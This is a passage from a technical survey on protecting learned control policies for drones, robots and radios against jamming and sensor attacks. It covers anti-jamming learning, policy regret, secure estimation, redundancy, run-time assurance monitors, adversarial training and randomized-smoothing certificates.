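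When the jammer moved closer to the transmitter, the share of jammed slots rose sharply, then fell within a few training episodes. An episode lasts 200 slots, or eight seconds at the drone's rate. This recovery is fast enough for a file transfer but too slow for the simulated quadrotor described earlier, which crashed after less than a second of jamming.

With two channels, the jammer has an 80% chance of staying on its channel if it has just jammed a message there, and an 80% chance of moving if it hasn't. A radio that changed channel after every slot would therefore avoid it about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% that random hopping guarantees. A jammer that learned would soon predict such regular changes.

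The same paper warns that policies trained against jammers that ignore the transmitter's actions fail against more sophisticated jammers that adapt. Its own jammer reacts to the transmitter, but by a fixed rule. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar approach to several transmitters at once. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (2025) uses a harder opponent, a jammer that is itself a learned policy, trained to do as much long-term damage as possible.

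### Why a small regret can mislead

Theorists measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a radio sends one message in each of 1,000 slots and 800 get through. If the best single channel was channel 5, which the jammer left free in 850 slots, the radio's regret is 50 messages. A good learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of slots, so its regret per slot shrinks towards zero.

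This guarantee is useful in simple cases. If 16 channels are equally good and a jammer blocks one at a time, the channel it blocks least is free in at least 15 of every 16 slots on average. A radio with almost no regret does nearly as well as if it had always used that channel, so however the jammer reacts, it gets about 93.75% of its messages through, which is the value of the game.

But a small regret means little if every fixed choice is bad. In the 2020 simulation, each channel was good only 12.5% of the time, so a radio that stayed on one channel could have succeeded at most that often. The undefended radio succeeded 14% of the time, so by this measure it had no regret, even though the jammer had taken away most of its successes.

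The usual definition of regret also assumes that the jammer would have done the same thing whatever the radio chose. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this compares the learner's loss with an outcome that could never happen, because the opponent would have to respond to the learner's real choices while the learner made different ones. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had made the other choices from the start and the opponent had responded to those.

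For example, suppose a jammer watches only the first slot. If the radio starts on channel 1, the jammer blocks every channel from then on; otherwise, it never transmits. A radio that starts on channel 1 loses nearly everything. Its ordinary regret is zero because every other channel was blocked too, but its policy regret is the whole loss. Arora and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no learner can keep policy regret small against every opponent with unlimited memory.

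Another of their examples uses EXP3, a standard algorithm that gives each option a probability and lowers it after bad results. The opponent runs the same calculations and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability. For a radio, this means the jammer picks its channel with the same probabilities as the radio does. The radio ends up hopping evenly over its 16 channels and loses one message in 16. If it had stayed on one channel, the jammer, following the same calculations, would have moved away from that channel, and the radio would have lost almost nothing. Its policy regret is therefore large, but it still gets the game value. A large policy regret may only mean that the radio missed a chance to exploit a badly designed jammer.

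The problem becomes solvable if the opponent's response depends only on the last m slots. The learner can then hold each choice for a batch of more than m slots and learn only from the batch's average result. Arora and colleagues prove that, when the set of options is fixed, policy regret over T slots then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average regret per slot shrinks as T grows.

The 2020 jammer reloaded its original policy in every cycle, so it effectively lost what it had learned after about 2,000 slots. Wang and colleagues didn't test a radio that judged its behaviour over longer batches. Such a radio would measure how well each policy works once the jammer has responded, so it would no longer favour its old policy just because that policy works while the jammer is silent. It would have to choose between hopping policies rather than single channels, since holding one channel for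 a whole batch would make it an easy target.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the theory to learners that can't observe the true state. Its algorithm commits to one policy for a period and ends the period early if the data don't fit its model of the opponent. Policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. The proof requires that the opponent has limited memory, that the learner's observations are informative enough, and that a small change in the learner's policy causes only a small change in the opponent's response. A jammer that goes silent as soon as success passes 30% may not meet the last condition.

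### Learning the jammer's rule

A radio can learn much faster if it knows what kind of opponent it faces. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) simulated a radar that divides each pulse into four parts and chooses one of three frequencies for each, which gives 81 combinations. The radar can tell from the echo which frequencies the jammer used, so it can calculate how well every combination would have worked, including the 80 it didn't try.

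Their most successful method also assumes that the jammer follows a fixed rule based on the last few pulses. It counts what the jammer did after each recent history and keeps a separate strategy for each history. The table shows roughly how many pulses the radar needed before it consistently reached an SINR of 3 dB, meaning a signal twice as strong as the interference and noise combined.

| Method | Jammer ignores the radar | Jammer follows a strict rule | Jammer follows a partly random rule |
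|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | 9,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Deep Q-network, a common form of reinforcement learning | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1.2 million |
| Uses the jammer's last action | 1,500 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Models the jammer's rule | 8 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

Against the strict rule, all four methods steadily reduced their regret per pulse relative to the best fixed strategy, but two never reached 3 dB. Low regret here meant only that a method did as well as a fixed strategy that wasn't good enough.

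Liu, Pu and colleagues therefore also use a stricter measure, which compares the radar with the best choice for each separate pulse. They prove that the regret of their most successful method, measured this way, grows with the square root of the product of the number of pulses and the number of possible histories. If a history includes the last two pulses from both sides, there are more than 43 million possible histories. Their formula then guarantees a result better than the worst possible one only after about 750 million pulses, or almost nine days at the simulated 1,000 pulses a second. In the simulations the radar learned within seconds, probably because it met far fewer histories.

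The method also depends on the jammer keeping the same rule. The radar estimates that rule from the entire record, so after a long period of one behaviour, new evidence would take a while to outweigh the old. A jammer that retrains between attacks, like the one from 2020, could exploit this delay.

### Attacking the jammer's own policy

A jammer that uses a learned policy is also open to attacks on learned policies. It has to observe its target, and the target controls much of what it observes. The 2020 radio exploited this by using bad channels on purpose to spoil the jammer's training.

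In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attack learned jammers by changing a radar's pulses. They train a substitute for the jammer's policy on examples of its behaviour, then use the substitute's gradients to find changes that lead the jammer to choose badly, much as the 2017 attacks did with Atari images. The radar can't alter the jammer's input directly, so each change has to produce pulses that the radar can transmit. In their experiments, the altered pulses disrupted learned jammers and improved the radar's target detection.

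This defence needs examples of the jammer's behaviour, which a radar might not have before the first attack. The jammer can also retrain on the altered pulses, or switch to a random rule that ignores what it observes. The radar would still gain from the switch, because a jammer that chooses at random can't hit more often than chance. But that gain may be much smaller than the one measured against a fixed learned jammer.

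### Should the drone keep learning in flight?

Who gains depends largely on which side can learn faster. The table shows how long the training in these simulations would take at the drone's rate of 25 slots a second. A 400-second flight has 10,000 slots.

| Learning step | Slots | Time at the drone's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 jammer retrains between attacks | 200 | 8 seconds |
| Radar learns a jammer's fixed rule | 1,200 to 2,200 | 48 to 88 seconds |
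| 2021 jammer trains from scratch | 20,000 | 13 minutes |
| 2020 jammer listens before its first attack | 200,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 2020 radio trains from scratch | 500,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 2021 radios collect policies for their defence | 1.45 million | 16 hours |

An attacker can do the slow part of its learning in advance by watching earlier flights, and then needs only seconds to adjust. The drone can also train in advance, but it can't practise against a particular jammer until that jammer attacks. Continued learning therefore helps the drone most against interference that follows a stable rule, such as a simple reactive jammer or other users with regular habits. Continued learning is risky against a jammer that learns faster than the drone and can choose when the drone sees undisturbed channels.

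The drone can limit that risk by comparing its learned policy with random hopping. If the drone hops at random among 16 equally good channels, a jammer that blocks one of them should stop about 6 of every 100 commands. The chance of it stopping 16 or more is below 1 in 1,000. If the learned policy loses 16 or more commands out of 100, the jammer has probably learned to predict it, and the drone should return to random hopping and stop updating the policy. This check needs only four seconds of data. None of these studies tested such a rule, and the threshold would have to be higher under heavy fading. A jammer could trigger the switch on purpose, but it would then stop only about one command in 16.

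## Do extra sensors, links and backup controllers protect a learned policy?

Redundancy is the use of spare sensors, links or controllers that can stand in for one that fails. How much it helps depends on whether one event can disable the spares too. Suppose a drone measures its height with three units, each unit is wrong 10% of the time, and the drone follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two units are wrong at once is

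3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose a fault in the shared power supply also disables all three units 5% of the time. This is a common-cause failure, and it raises the error rate to

0.05 + 0.95 · 0.028 = 0.077

or about 7.7%. Two more units on the same supply would only lower it to 5.8%, and no number of extra units could bring it below 5%.

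An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure. Noise on the satellite-navigation frequencies blocks three identical receivers as easily as one, whereas an attacker who crafts a false signal has to make compromises to fool several receivers. A satellite receiver, a camera and a pressure sensor are harder to disable together, because the attacker needs a different method for each.

The drone also has to combine its readings in a way that can ignore a false one. If two units report a height of 10 metres and the third reports 40, the average is 20 but the median is still 10.

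### How many attacked sensors can a controller tolerate?

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a controller can recover the true state of a machine although some of its sensors are lying. Their model is

x(t+1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, and A describes how it changes from one step to the next. C describes what each of the p sensors measures, and y is the list of readings. The attacker adds e, which can be arbitrarily large, to the readings from q of the sensors, and these sensors stay the same throughout.

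If an attacker can alter up to q sensors, the controller can always recover the state as long as any two different states would produce different readings over time on more than 2q sensors. Otherwise, the attacker can pick a false state whose readings differ from the true state's on only 2q sensors, and alter half of those to match it. Those 2q sensors are then evenly split between the two states and the remaining sensors fit both, so the controller cannot tell which state is true.

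So q must be less than half of p. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all combinations of A and C reach this limit, so a typical machine with three or four sensors tolerates one attacked sensor, and one with five tolerates two.

Some realistic machines are exceptions. Suppose a drone has two position sensors and a speed sensor, and the attacker adds five metres to every reading from one position sensor. The speed reading is consistent with both positions, so the drone can't tell which is false, even though only one of its three sensors is under attack. Replacing the speed sensor with a third position sensor would help, because the drone could identify the false position by comparing all three and still calculate its speed from successive positions.

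To find the attacked sensors, the controller looks for the smallest set of sensors that, if false, would explain all the readings. This search quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues give a faster method, which minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors, but it may tolerate fewer attacks.

Both methods require the controller to know A and C. Fawzi and colleagues show that engineers can design the estimator separately and combine it with any standard controller that uses the state. A learned policy whose inputs are position and speed could therefore take them from such an estimator.

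### When the policy works from images

For a policy that works directly from images, C would have to predict every pixel from the state of the machine, which would require a model of the lighting and of everything in view. A robot arm's joint sensors show where the gripper is, but often only the camera shows where the bottle is, so there is no other reading to compare with the camera's.

Researchers have trained detectors that need no model of the scene to recognise when such a policy is failing. *SAFE* (2025) calculates a failure score from the internal features of a vision-language-action model (VLA). It was trained on some tasks and tested on others. In some of the failed runs shown in the paper, it raised the alarm only after the policy had frozen.

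*FailureSpot* (2026) instead gets its training signal from the size of the robot's movements and how consistent they are over time, because a failing policy may keep repeating nearly the same movements.

These detectors are useful for ordinary failures, but they don't provide the guarantee that secure estimation does. A patch that changes the policy's internal features also changes *SAFE*'s input, so an attacker might fool the policy and the detector at once.

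### Do learned models fail on the same inputs?

An ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, helps only to the extent that its members fail on different inputs. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured this in CARLA, a driving simulator. One test used a single model on images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart, and the other used up to five models on images from the same camera. The table shows how often at least one version was right about an object and how often every version was, counting missed objects and false detections as errors.

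| Versions | Several cameras: at least one right | Several cameras: all right | Several models: at least one right | Several models: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 76.7% | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 73.9% | 93.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 68.7% | 95.6% | 62.8% |

Two versions with different cameras were both wrong 15.5% of the time, and two with different models were both wrong 9.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent, as the simple voting calculation assumes, both versions would have been wrong less than 4% of the time. Different models therefore gave more protection than different cameras, but much less than independent errors would have given. Models from the same family shared more errors than models with different designs.

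An ensemble's vote can be wrong even when some of its members are right. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single model reached 0.588. Keeping every detection that at least half the models supported gave 0.609 with four models but 0.559 with five. Using five cameras instead of the central camera alone lowered the score from 0.522 to 0.374, because the outer cameras had a poorer view of the objects used for scoring.

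These errors happen without an attack, but an attacker can make models fail together more often. For example, the patch from *One Patch, Many Policies* transferred to four other robot policies.

There is less evidence on how often robot policies fail together. *FailureSpot* reports that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found repetitive movements and unstable grasps in every policy it tested, although some policies recovered much better than others. For a vote, however, it matters more whether policies fail on the same task at the same moment, because two policies that both drop the bottle can't correct each other, even if they drop it in different ways.

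Policies are also harder to combine than object detectors, because several actions may be correct. If one policy steers left around a pillar and another steers right, the average of their actions leads straight into it.

Independently written programs can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, written by AI coding agents, on a million inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, but versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Backup controllers written by several coding agents may therefore give less protection than they seem to.

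*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a useful measure of this loss, called redundancy effectiveness. If voting should reduce failures from 10% to 2.8% but only reduces them to 6.4%, its effectiveness is 50%, because it achieves half of the expected improvement.

### Two sensors, with one doing most of the work

Cars often combine a camera with radar, which works in darkness and fog. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether this combination still works when one of the two sensors is attacked. They altered recorded driving data and ran it through five models that either detect objects or estimate distances. The table shows results for four of the models.

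| Model | Camera images moderately blurred | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|
| CRN, detects objects | Accuracy falls 24% | Accuracy falls 3% |
| RADIANT, detects objects | Accuracy falls 25% | Accuracy falls 3% |
| Cam&mmWave, estimates distance | Error rises 392% | Error rises 3% |
| DORN, estimates distance | Error rises 247% | Error rises 2% |

The two attacks aren't precisely matched in strength, but even removing most of the radar data hardly mattered. Zhou and colleagues explain that these models rely mainly on the camera. The object detectors commonly use the image to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match. This filters out false radar readings but could also discard correct ones when the camera misses an object.

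The radar in these models therefore provides little backup. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future models estimate how reliable each sensor is and switch to the other if one fails badly. They didn't test such a design or measure how a car would drive with the disturbed data.

### Switching to a second network

*Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues, 2026) tested a spare radio link on a physical robot. A small wheeled TurtleBot3 drove around a one-metre square while a stationary transmitter two to four metres away jammed its Wi-Fi for five seconds.

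A separate receiver on the robot measured the radio spectrum. The detector reduced each measurement to five numbers, including the average power and how evenly the power was spread across frequencies. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then estimated the probability of jamming. The robot declared an attack after three positive results in a row.

The robot had two Wi-Fi adapters, one connected at 2.4 GHz and the other at 5 GHz. Both stayed connected, so the robot could switch networks just by sending its data through the other adapter. With a single adapter, it had to disconnect, find the other network and log in again.

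| Method | Average time to restore the connection | Typical path error |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, fixed detection threshold | 6.0 seconds | Not reported |
| One adapter, learned detector | 2.5 seconds | 2.84 cm |
| Two adapters, learned detector | 0.14 seconds | 0.60 cm |

The second adapter reduced the path error by 79%. Barajas and colleagues also claim that the worst lap with two adapters was better than the best lap with one, but it was slightly worse, with an error of 0.88 centimetres compared with 0.70.

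The 0.14 seconds doesn't include the time to detect the jamming. The detector with a fixed threshold took about 0.6 seconds, which the paper attributes to collecting 75 samples. At the stated 2.5 million samples a second, collecting 75 would take only 30 microseconds, so most of the delay must have another cause. The paper gives no separate delay for the learned detector.

If detection took 0.6 seconds on the drone from the first section, the drone would lose about 19 commands before the second link took over. The whole interruption would last 0.74 seconds, about as long as the jamming that crashed the simulated quadrotor. The TurtleBot3 moved at about 7 centimetres per second, so it had far more time to switch links. A faster machine could send every command over both links at once, which avoids the detection delay but doubles the traffic.

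Both networks also came from the same router, so a router failure would have cut both links. The jammer transmitted a simple tone in one band and didn't follow the robot to the other. Barajas and colleagues leave for future work jammers that switch bands or react to the robot's transmissions. The jamming detector was the only learned model, but the failover should also work for a learned policy because it only changes the route the commands take.

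### Which side of the link is the backup on?

Run-time assurance protects a machine from its own controller. While an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, runs the machine, a monitor tracks the state and switches to a simpler, verified controller if the state gets too close to danger. Engineers only have to verify the backup and the switching rule, not the learned policy.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 5 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5 metres to stop, plus one metre if the switch takes 0.2 seconds. At three metres from the wall, the drone is still undamaged, but it is too late to switch. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes confusing safe states with recoverable ones as a common error in applied work.

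A backup on the ground can't protect the drone from jamming. Suppose the monitor on the ground orders the drone to brake just as a jammer blocks the link for 0.8 seconds. The backup calculates the correct command, but the drone never receives it and keeps flying at the same speed. It travels four metres before the first braking command arrives, and stops after 6.5 metres in total.

A backup controller on the drone could start braking after five missed commands, or 0.2 seconds, and stop it after 3.5 metres, but the controller needs its own power and a way to measure speed without the radio link.

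Haroon and colleagues simulated denial-of-service attacks on learned policies that had a backup. The backup replaced a policy's command with one from a hand-designed controller before transmission, so it couldn't help a jammed actuator, which held the last command it had received. The jammer succeeded in every run, which shows that this arrangement fails under jamming. It doesn't show that run-time assurance fails in general, because they didn't test a backup on the machine itself.

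Such a backup could be little more than a tilt sensor and a simple controller that keeps the machine upright. The drone's fast onboard loop already does part of this job. But if the backup lands the drone whenever the link fails, a jammer can end any flight without causing a crash.

### When the monitor receives false data

Run-time assurance also depends on the monitor being able to determine the state. Al-Eryani examined an attacker who can influence the learned policy's decisions and falsify q of the monitor's measurement channels. The monitor is allowed to switch to the backup controller only after the state has left a defined normal region. Without measurement noise, it can guarantee safety only if any two different states give different measurements on more than 2q channels, the same condition as in secure estimation.

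Al-Eryani simulated a mobile network with six cells in a ring, where a learned policy controls how much load each cell carries. The monitor had six channels based on reports from phones and two counters inside the base stations. It could tolerate one false channel, but an attacker who falsified two could make an overloaded network look exactly like a normal one.

One monitor accepted the wrong explanation for the readings and never switched to the backup, and the load's deviation from its target reached 53 times the safe limit. Another monitor considered every state that could explain the readings and switched if any of them was too close to the limit. It did so when the deviation reached 58% of the limit. But an attacker can trigger the backup at will by pushing the network towards the limit.

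The monitor doesn't always need to know the full state. When the safety rule concerned only the total load, the monitor tolerated three false channels instead of one. With three trusted counters in the base stations, it could tolerate all six phone channels being false. Two neighbouring counters worked better than two on opposite sides of the ring, so spreading sensors out isn't always best.

For the drone, trusted measurements could come from sensors wired directly to the onboard backup. An attacker who can only jam the radio link can't interfere with these sensors, but some attackers can, since loud sound can disturb a drone's gyroscope. Al-Eryani's calculations also rely on a linear model of the network. With measurement noise, safety is no longer certain, because the monitor may occasionally rule out the true state.

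### Recovery after an attack

Once a machine has detected an attack, it still has to get back to a safe state. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 papers on this problem in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*. They call recovery "shallow" if the machine keeps its normal controller and corrects the inputs, for example by excluding a suspicious sensor. In "deep" recovery, a dedicated controller takes over and steers the machine back to safety.

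Shallow recovery may not be enough for a learned policy with a memory, like that of Saj and colleagues. Excluding a false sensor leaves its older readings in the policy's input. The recovery system would have to replace those readings too, which requires knowing when the attack began. Lu and colleagues describe some work on estimating this time.

Faster detection usually means more false alarms. Suppose a detector checks for an attack 25 times a second and gives a false positive on 1% of checks. If one positive is enough to trigger an alarm, it raises a false alarm about every four seconds. Requiring three in a row, as in the TurtleBot3 experiment, reduces this to about one every 11 hours if the errors are independent, but adds at least 0.08 seconds to the detection time. Real interference often lasts for several checks, so the errors would not be independent and false alarms would be more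 frequent.

How cautious the detector should be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Switching needlessly between two connected Wi-Fi adapters interrupts the robot for a fraction of a second, so its detector can be sensitive. An unnecessary emergency landing does much more harm. Excluding a healthy sensor can also be harmful, because a drone that goes from three position sensors to two can no longer tell which one is false if they disagree. An attacker could cause a false alarm about one sensor and then attack another.

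Lu and colleagues cite work on attacks that detectors can't find, and on keeping a machine safe anyway by limiting the damage such attacks could do. For example, if false satellite signals can shift a drone's estimated position by up to two metres without being noticed, the drone has to stay two metres further from every wall, even when nobody is attacking it.

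## Do adversarial training and robustness proofs hold against physical attackers?

Adversarial training means attacking a policy while it learns, so that it learns to cope with attacks. This has made simulated robots much harder to disrupt with small errors in their sensor readings, although new attackers often do more damage than the ones a policy trained against. A robustness certificate proves that performance stays above a stated level under every attack within a stated bound. A physical attacker can exceed that bound by moving closer, or can block messages, which the bound does not cover.

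### False observations of a true world

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the usual model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s), which it has to pick from a set of allowed observations B(s). The policy chooses its action from the false observation, but the world moves on from the true state:

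a ~ π(· | ν(s)), then s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

For example, if a drone is one metre from a wall and B(s) allows position errors of up to half a metre, the attacker can make the drone observe a distance of 1.5 metres, but the true distance is still one metre. In most experiments, B(s) contains every observation in which no number is off by more than ε, the same per-step bound as in the 2017 Atari attacks.

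A policy that is best without an attacker can be useless in this model. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the attacker can make such a policy choose the wrong action every time, so it earns less reward than a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random, and in fact earns none.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Let D be the largest share of the policy's probability that the attacker can shift between actions in any state. Then

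reward lost ≤ α · D

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects an error in the 2020 formula for α. The corrected formula is α = 2·r/(1 − β)², where r is the largest reward in one step and β is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

With β = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 20,000, but the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift less than 0.5% of the probability. It is still a useful guide to training, because it gives a reason to penalise a policy for changing its action when the observation moves within B(s).

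Zhang and colleagues added this penalty to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On a simulated humanoid, it raised the reward under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074, and the reward without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. Simply attacking the policy during training worked badly. When they did this in half of the training steps for Hopper, a one-legged robot, its reward without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174.

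### An attacker found by reinforcement learning

In a follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for the worst possible attacker. As in the simulated sports, they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against a frozen policy, without using the policy's weights. Here the attacker's actions are false observations, and it gains reward whenever the policy loses reward.

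Ant, a four-legged robot, normally earned a reward of 5,687. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, because the robot stopped moving. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot run backwards.

Alternating training improves the policy while holding such an attacker fixed, then improves the attacker while holding the policy fixed, and repeats this many times. The strongest version also included the 2020 penalty and gave the policy a memory of earlier observations.

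Memory helps because some weaknesses do not come from neural networks. In a small grid world, the 2021 paper used a simple table to store the policy that works best without an attacker. An attacker who could shift the observed position by one square made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy with memory avoided almost all of the damage.

Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on how much reward an attack may take away, and adjust the weight of the penalty during training to keep the estimated loss below that limit. They tested each policy against 2,328 trained attackers. The table shows the normal reward followed by the lowest reward under attack, and the last column gives their most robust policy for each robot.

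| Robot | No defence, 2021 | 2020 penalty | Alternating training with memory and penalty, 2021 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 | 2,617 → 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 | 4,983 → 4,802 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 | Not tested |

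The only large improvement since 2021 is on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and even that comparison is rough. The 2021 figures are for the median of 21 trained policies, while Andam and colleagues report the best policy they found. They also average only the middle half of runs, so a robot that falls over in a fifth of its runs could score about as well as one that never falls, a difference that would matter a great deal for a drone.

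### A high score may mean a weak attacker

Researchers can only report the strongest attacker they found, and a stronger one may exist. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), one robustly trained Walker2d policy scored 4,101 against an attacker trained with PPO, but 293 against the same type of attacker trained with SAC, another common algorithm. On Hopper, the PPO attacker was stronger, with scores of 1,528 against it and 3,686 against the SAC attacker.

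Similarly, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that an Ant policy trained with the 2020 penalty scored 4,227 against one learned attacker and 2,355 against another. Andam and colleagues trained all their reinforcement-learning attackers with PPO, so a different algorithm might lower the scores they reported too.

A physical attacker would struggle to match these attackers, which practised on the exact victim for as long as they needed and saw its true state at every step. The scores may therefore understate how well a policy would survive a typical attacker, though they may still overstate how well it would survive the worst one.

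### Attacks on actions

An attacker can also change the policy's commands on their way to the motors. The policy still sees the true state, so it can correct the error at the next step.

*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) tested adversarial training on a simulated lunar lander with two engine controls. Scores above 2.5 meant the lander landed with its engines switched off, and scores below 1 meant it crashed or flew out of view.

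| Attack used in training and testing | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, attack | Trained policy, no attack | Trained policy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one control | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Spread over both controls | 2.21 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Both trained policies did better under attack than without one. They had been attacked at every step of training, so normal flight was probably less familiar to them. Tan and colleagues tested each policy only against the attack used in its training and left other attacks to future work.

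Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an attacker to steer a simulated robot to goal locations the attacker chose. The attacker saw only the robot's commands and the robot's distance from the chosen goal. Under attack, the robot reached the attacker's goals 10.8 times per run on average and its own goals about once. After adversarial training, the robot under attack reached the attacker's goals 6.0 times and its own 5.7 times. Without an attack, it reached 9.4 of its own goals, down from 11.5 before the training.

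Adversarial training worked only when Lee and colleagues started from a policy that could already do the task. Policies trained under attack from the beginning didn't learn to resist it. The attacker also stayed fixed during the successful training, and the researchers expect a fixed attacker to do poorly against a policy that has changed a lot. An attacker that retrained might recover some of its success.

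They also found that policies that often used full power in one direction or the other were harder to steer. This finding seems to conflict with the 2020 penalty, which encourages a policy to respond smoothly to its observations. Constant switching between extremes would also wear out a real machine's parts.

### Do defences work against other disturbances?

More recent evidence suggests that the two aims are compatible. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust training methods and 6 ordinary ones on 220 disturbances. Alternating training with memory and the smoothness penalty did best against changed observations, which it was trained on. It also did best against changed actions, without having been trained on them. Training on varied physics, such as different masses and friction, did best against changed physics and also against delays.

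Robust methods scored 10.3 points more than ordinary ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points more under the strongest, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score for each task. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, even the two best methods fell below half their normal scores. A jammed drone in strong wind also faces several disturbances at once.

### Proving that a decision won't change

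Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that defended the radio classifier, can also certify a policy's decisions without any analysis of the neural network. For a policy that chooses among a few actions, such as radio channels, it works as follows:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the observation, for example 1,000, and find the action that the policy chooses most often.
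2. Calculate from the votes a share p that the winning action would almost certainly exceed with unlimited copies.
3. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share p of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. It is 1 for 84%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and no perturbation smaller than R can change the winning action.

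The proof works because an attacker who moves the observation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case for the defender, the policy picks the winning action everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and another action everywhere on the other side. If the winning action has 84% of the votes, the boundary is one standard deviation of the noise from the centre of the cloud, and the attacker has to move the centre that far to tie the vote.

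With σ = 0.01 and p = 84%, R is 0.01, which is small for an image. The 2017 Atari attack changed each of 28,224 numbers by 0.001, but its total size was 0.168, about 17 times as large as R. More noise gives a larger radius as long as the policy's choices stay consistent, but it also hides details that the policy needs.

A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. Zhang and colleagues calculated how far a network's output can move under attack, and used this to find the share of actions they could certify, meaning that no allowed attack could change them. One of their Pong policies got a perfect score with and without an attack, but none of its actions had a certificate.

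### Converting the radius into a distance

A simplified calculation, which doesn't come from a published study, shows what such a radius means for an attacker with a transmitter. It leaves out fading and antenna gain and applies only to a policy that reads radio measurements directly. Suppose the attacker's signal changes the policy's observation by

K · (d₀/d)^γ · √P

Here P is the transmit power, d is the distance and γ sets how quickly the amplitude falls. K is the size of the change at the reference distance d₀ when P is 1. The change is smaller than R, so the certificate holds, at every distance beyond

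d = d₀ · (K·√P / R)^(1/γ)

With K = √P = 1, d₀ = 1 metre and R = 0.01, the certificate rules out a successful attack from at least 100 metres away for γ = 1, which describes free space, and from at least 10 metres away for γ = 2. At shorter distances the attack may still fail, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

P must be the attacker's peak power. An attacker that transmits only 1% of the time can transmit at 100 times its average power, which makes the amplitude ten times as large. The certificate then holds only beyond 1,000 metres for γ = 1, or about 32 metres for γ = 2. An antenna that concentrates 100 times as much power on the receiver has the same effect. Reflections can also add up at the receiver, so a real guarantee would need a safety margin.

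### From one decision to a whole flight

If every decision in a flight has a certificate that covers the attack, the attacker can't change any of them. But if only 99% of 1,000 decisions have one, about ten don't, and a single wrong decision can take the drone into situations that nobody has checked.

Smoothing can also provide a guarantee for the whole flight. The drone adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the result, and engineers use many simulated flights to estimate the share p that succeeds without an attack. Under attack, the chance of success is at least

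Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

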